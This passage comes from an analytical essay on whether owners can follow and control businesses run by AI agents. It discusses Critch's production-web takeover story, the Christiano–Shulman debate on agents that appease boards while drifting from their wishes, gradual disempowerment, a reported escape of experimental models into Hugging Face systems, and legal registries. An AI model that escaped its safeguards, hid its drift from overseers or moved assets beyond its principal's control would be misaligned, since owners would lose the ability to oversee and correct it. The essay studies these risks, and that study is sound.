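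An auditor can tell the owner that she has a 3% chance of losing the warehouse company in return for cheaper loans, but it is up to her whether to accept that risk and whether to stay in the refrigerated trucking business. To decide, she probably needs to understand no more than a page about each, but she has to understand it herself. An auditor who decided for her would be guessing what she wants, as the agent does.

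None of these checks can show the owner that she has asked all the right questions. One participant in Project Deal found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste remarkably well after an interview of less than ten minutes. An auditor would have found a proper record of a deal that both sides had agreed to. The participant noticed the problem without help, but only after he had seen the snowboard.

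## Whether competition leaves room for holdings an owner can follow

Every check the owner of the 60 companies adds takes time or money, and her rivals may skip it. If her accountant reads each long lease before her agent signs, a competitor whose agent signs immediately may get the warehouse. Even if she wants holdings she can follow, she may not be able to insist on them and stay competitive.

### The production web

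Andrew Critch described how this might happen to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, technology firms sell "management assistants" that study a company's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that hold back start losing to their competitors. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, forming a network Critch calls the production web. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their staff, who retire on generous terms. Ordinary banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without the usual trail of payments.

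Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to persuade a court that the companies are harming anyone. The boards still exist, but are overwhelmed and can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

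Critch tells three versions of the story. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand more detailed reports. A few countries then attract business by demanding less, and the stricter ones have to relax their rules or fall behind. All three end the same way, because the pressure to produce doesn't depend on who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person usually catches up.

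The story is an illustration, and it goes much further than the owner's problem. But well before the ending, the boards are in her position. They have full legal authority over companies that seem to be doing well, but they don't know what those companies are for.

### Why the chief executive doesn't explain

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano objected that the story seemed to need disloyal AI systems. He argued that a loyal company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked when and why it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain what was happening to the board if its members were worried.

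Critch answered that by then the board would have given up most of those meetings. At first the chief executive checks in regularly, and the board's comments help it stay close to what the board wants. Then the board decides that the meetings are making the company sluggish. The chief executive warns that without them its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to slow down too, but they never manage to agree on it. (Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.)

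Christiano didn't accept that the agents in this story are loyal. He considers a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its principal content with each decision while moving further from what she really wants. He would say the same of an agent that takes someone's property and returns it only if she checks every day.

They were partly arguing about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, and thinks it is dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as 1. If each of the owner's 9,000 contracts has a 99.99% chance of being one she would want, the chance that she would want all of them is about 41%. But she can live with one bad truck lease, so this matters mainly if a single contract could ruin her.

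The answer also depends on what the chief executive knows. If it can see that the company is drifting from what the board wants and says nothing, Christiano is right, and competition doesn't excuse its silence. An agent can sign first and report afterwards, so telling the board barely slows it down. But meetings also teach the agent what the board wants. Without them, its understanding can slowly go out of date, and neither the agent nor the board may notice. Such an agent is still trying to do what its principal wants, because it warned her what would be lost by hurrying and then followed her instruction to hurry.

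Another commenter thought the two might be imagining different check-ins. If one team can do a check-in within a couple of days, a company that skips it starts out only slightly off course. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, skipping it is a much more serious failure. The owner's check-ins were probably easy in the first month. By the third year, somebody would have to understand how the companies fit together to do a useful one.

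Christiano conceded that people would be reasonably happy with many misaligned systems of this type, because the systems would appear to do a good job, please the board and pass the best audits that people can follow. Commercial pressure might therefore not be enough to produce safe systems.

### Advisers who would raise the alarm

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-term effects of AI, sided with Christiano, arguing that if AI advisers are merely honest with the people they work for, they will tell governments and companies that the race is about to kill them. Few governments would have to act, because the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China then produced about 40% of the world's output by his figures, and they have regulated companies for much weaker reasons than survival. Shulman concluded that aligning each AI system reasonably well with its own principal would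 remove most of the risk. He acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with loyal advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century because two or more cultures had lost control over technology by competing with each other.

Shulman's argument is strongest when everyone needs to avoid the same catastrophe. Governments won't hold emergency talks because an owner of 60 companies can't sell one of them. Her agent and her rivals' agents can warn their owners that they are losing control, but each owner may still carry on because the others do.

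Honest advisers can also be wrong. One commenter described leaders who let AI systems make military decisions because the systems are excellent at other things, and then end up in a war that neither they nor the systems expected. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough to get that much authority should be able to forecast the danger. That seems likely for wars, which people have studied for centuries, but it is less clear for a group of companies that only one agent understands. That agent could be superb at negotiating leases and poor at predicting how 60 companies fail together.

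### What it costs to wait

Christiano also doubted that people who spend something on their own values would lose much ground to people who don't. In his example, everyone else saves 99% of their income on average and he saves 95%. He wrote that his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.

That looks too pessimistic. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share saved, then while the economy grows 10,000-fold his own wealth grows by

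10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,890

so his share falls by about 31%. It would fall by half only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. The correction helps his argument.

By the same arithmetic, an owner whose simpler arrangement earns 10.5% a year instead of 11% would be about 4% behind her rivals after ten years and 20% behind after fifty. This is encouraging for her, because many people would accept that gap to know what they own.

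But this assumes that she loses a little of every deal, and by waiting she may lose some deals entirely, because a landlord with one warehouse can let it only once. She can limit these losses by choosing which contracts have to wait. Suppose that of the 250 contracts her agent signs each month, it holds back only the 15 that involve new companies, guarantees or leases longer than five years. Reading them takes her seven and a half hours. If faster rivals take a third of them, she loses five contracts a month, or 2% of the total. They would be among the larger ones, so the loss in money could be well above 2%.

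Whether she can afford this on her own depends on how much business moves to the faster side. Suppose that check-ins are worth $100,000 a year to her, in mistakes avoided and control kept, and just as much to a competing owner. If one of them drops check-ins and the other doesn't, $150,000 of profit moves to the one who dropped them. The owner's gain is then:

| | Her rival keeps check-ins | Her rival drops them |
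|---|---|---|
| She keeps check-ins | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| She drops them | $150,000 | $0 |

She and her rival are each $50,000 better off without check-ins, whatever the other does. So both drop them and end up with nothing, although each would prefer that both had kept them. If only $60,000 moved, each would do better to keep check-ins whatever the other did, and neither would need help from the law.

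Christiano and Critch disagree about which case is typical. Christiano thinks that looking after human values takes very few resources once AI systems are loyal, so most people could do it on their own. Critch expects coordination to be burdensome and the advantage of ignoring those values to be substantial in the early years. He fears that people who want more influence will find it easiest to copy or invest in whoever is growing fastest, and so spread a way of doing business that they don't approve of. Christiano asked why businesses run only for growth would be ahead to begin with, since people with other aims can also reinvest nearly everything. Critch answered that groups that share a simple aim coordinate better. Christiano didn't see why they would coordinate, since a company that gives its discoveries to competitors does worse than one that sells them.

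Neither had measurements. The early products give Critch some support, because Bank of Bots sells credit partly by arguing that an agent shouldn't have to stop and wait for its owner. This shows that some people expect a market for fewer check-ins, but not that their customers will outcompete others.

### Owners whom nobody needs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power, even if each step looks sensible. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work. The changes can also reinforce each other, for instance when companies with few employees lobby for laws that suit them.

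An owner's title protects her only as far as the state is willing to enforce it, even if she looks safer than a worker in this account because her income comes from what she owns. Christiano named insecure property rights as one of the more obvious ways competition between AI-run economies could do harm. If the 60 companies would run just as well without her, and she can't say what they do, she contributes only her consent. A government short of money might then find her an easier target than an owner whose staff and customers would miss her.

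This is a theoretical argument about whole societies, and nobody can test it on one owner. But it counts against relying on legal title alone, because the ownership view rests on the assumption that courts will keep protecting people who play no part in what they own.

### Banks that slowed their own agents

Large US banks compete hard and have many reasons to automate, yet some of them tightened controls on their AI agents in 2026. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported the change on 23 November. It followed an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no bank had suffered a similar incident.

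The fuller account in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* relies on unnamed sources. Four of them said banks were limiting what internal agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. One said banks were also limiting how long an agent can run, keeping passwords and records out of its reach, and planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. Banks also need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved.

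Several of these measures would suit the owner. A limit on working time would serve as a compulsory check-in. A plan for running the business without the agent, similar to a bank's living will, would give her most of what she lacks. But the banks acted to prevent break-ins, and an agent could stay within all these limits while signing guarantees whose total nobody tracks.

The episode is still some evidence against the idea that competitors can never slow down. Unlike Critch's boards, which fail to agree, these banks appear to have slowed down without needing an agreement, after a scare they could all see. The case may not be typical, because banks have strict regulators and can lose far more from a security failure than from a slow quarter. A gradual loss of understanding also produces no comparable scare.

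A month earlier, banks had also restricted their customers' agents. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab said in October that they wouldn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and move money. Customers can still let other services read some of their data. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's own risk. Under its new terms, every transaction an agent starts counts as authorized by the customer, and the bank has no duty to monitor the agent.

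If the owner banked with one of the first three, a person would again have to approve her payments, so she would regularly see where the money goes. At Wells Fargo, her payments would stay fast, but she would bear all the risk. She could also move her accounts to a service such as Meow, which built its product for agents. The automated companies in Critch's third version similarly move their business to automated banks.

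Banks also have a financial interest in keeping people involved. National Law Review explains that agents could move household savings from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay at least 3.3%. On $100,000, that is at least $3,300 a year instead of about $100. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A rule that requires a person to take part in these decisions can therefore protect a bank's profits as much as its customers, and anyone proposing such a rule for owners should expect this objection.

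### Registers of agents and their authority

If competition keeps individual owners from insisting on holdings they can follow, a law could require everyone to have them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register of AI agents as part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They point out that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it is using.

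Under AULA, every AI system would be registered as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Contracts and other legal terms would be written in a form that software can check when an agent acts. Blycha and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include one that another agent created, so the register would cover the dozens of agents that the owner's agent has set up. She could look up which agents act in her name and under what authority without asking her own agent for the list.

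She would also have more power to stop an agent than she has now. She could revoke its registration, which would end its legal authority. Blycha and colleagues call this a legal kill switch. She could also set conditions in advance, such as a ban on any guarantee that would take one company's total above $1 million. The warehouse company's guarantees were for $200,000 each, so the software would have blocked the sixth. But revocation wouldn't release her from contracts the agent had already signed, and she could have written the ban only if she had known that her companies might guarantee each other's debts.

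AULA relies heavily on this sort of judgement, written in advance, to help people who are responsible for more agents than they can supervise. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, the human interface and people who stay outside the system among its limits, and they leave open whether it works in practice. AULA was still a proposal in November 2026. It would need a state to set up an independent register and probably to make registration a condition of doing business.

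### Companies that AI systems run and people own

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose registering companies instead of individual AI agents, because agents are very hard to count. An agent can copy itself 17 times, consult a different developer's model and delete the copies within an hour, and afterwards nobody can say which of them caused any harm that resulted. The companies would be of a new type, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run.

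An A-corp could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. It would act only through a digital signature. Its human owner would give the master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited keys to other agents, such as one that allows purchases up to $100 and another that lets an agent read settings but not change them. A bank or supplier would check the signature against a public register within a fraction of a second. If an agent tried to exceed its permission, the transaction would fail, like a card payment over the limit.

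The law would require an A-corp to disclose its human owner, and each signature would leave a permanent record of which key authorized what. The owner could therefore get a complete list of her companies and see who is allowed to make commitments for each one, and of what kind. An accountant who had to take over without the agent's help would find this much easier to work from than 9,000 files.

It is less clear what the owner could stop. In the design that Arbel and colleagues describe, the holder of the master key, normally an AI manager, can issue and revoke the other keys. The owner would need a master key herself, or a quick legal way to replace the manager's. She might also lose a defence she has today. An ordinary company can sometimes escape a contract by showing that an employee had no authority to sign it, but an A-corp would be bound by anything carrying a valid signature.

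Public permissions would also weaken an owner's position in bargaining. A seller who can read on the register that the owner's agent may spend up to $10,000 has a good reason to ask for $10,000. The owner could set the public limit higher than she wants to spend, but then it would protect her less.

Arbel and colleagues want victims to be able to find someone to sue, and they want the law to influence AI systems directly through the money those systems control. They don't aim to help owners understand their companies, and they count it as an advantage that nobody has to know how many AI systems run an A-corp, or what kind. They argue that an AI manager will share its keys only with systems it trusts to pursue the same goals, and that A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. They expect the survivors to act consistently, so that threats of fines and damages will work on them.

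This may be right, but the goals that survive are the managers'. Competition would remove an A-corp whose AI systems fight over its money, but not one that is profitable, consistent and doing something its owner never wanted. Critch's boards could own A-corps and be no better informed about whom their companies serve.

Arbel and colleagues cite scholars who object to the whole idea. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because criminals would be their main users, and he fears that such businesses will move to wherever the rules are weakest. Desai and Riedl hold that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy agents. Arbel and colleagues reply to the concern about weak rules that a country can control access to its markets and to computing power.

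They also worry that few people would adopt the system voluntarily, so they expect that the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public. A pedestrian can't check a vehicle's registration before it hits her. Some agents will lie about who they are, some customers want secrecy, and others would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The register needed for compulsory A-corps doesn't exist yet.

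### The debts that a register would miss

Both proposals are much better at showing what exists and who may act than what is owed. An accountant could use an A-corp's signatures to reconstruct the warehouse company's guarantees if he could read the signed contracts, but a buyer wouldn't find a total for those guarantees in the public register.

Public filing is part of the remedy. US lenders already file public notices when they take a company's inventory or equipment as security for a loan, so that other lenders can see who has first claim on them. Unsecured guarantees generally require no filing. If the law required one for guarantees between companies with the same owner, a stranger could find all eleven guarantees in a few minutes. Because every owner would have to file, none would lose business by filing, except to rivals in countries without the rule. The filings would expose owners'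 finances to competitors, as lenders' notices already do, and some owners would object.

Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and the need to fund each new A-corp to discourage AI systems from creating too many of them. But the owner's agent founded a company whenever doing so brought some small advantage in tax or liability, and a fee of a few hundred dollars wouldn't have stopped it. A duty to publish each new company's debts might have, because each one would have required more filings, and lenders could have seen how much the older companies had already promised.

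### Delaware and Argentina

Two governments have considered new types of company for AI agents. Arbel and colleagues note that the directors of a Delaware corporation must currently be people. This rule guarantees little more than a named person. Earlier in 2026, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez described a proposal to test a new legal form in Delaware, the Artificial Intelligence Company. A trial is a good way to find out whether owners can follow such companies if the organizers test for this, for instance by suspending a few agents for a week. If they measured only how many companies people formed and how much those companies earned, the trial would reward the speed that Critch worries about.

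Argentina's proposal raises a different problem because it would allow companies without human shareholders, according to La Nación. An owner could still hold the shares, and would then have whatever information and control Argentine law gives shareholders. But a company with no shareholders has no owner to keep informed, and nobody outside it has an owner's right to dismiss its agent. LoPucki's worry about crime applies more strongly to such a company than to an A-corp, which can always be traced to a disclosed person.

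Both were still proposals when those reports appeared. If either place adopts loose rules and companies start moving there, other jurisdictions will face the pressure Critch described in his third version. The owner might be among the first to benefit, without having asked to. Her agent is instructed to build something lasting, and a company that no heir can inherit, sell or break up would last longer than most. The agent could loyally move her best businesses into such a company and tell her so in a report she hadn't yet read. Unless the new company gave her rights in return, she would then have lost her title to those businesses as well.
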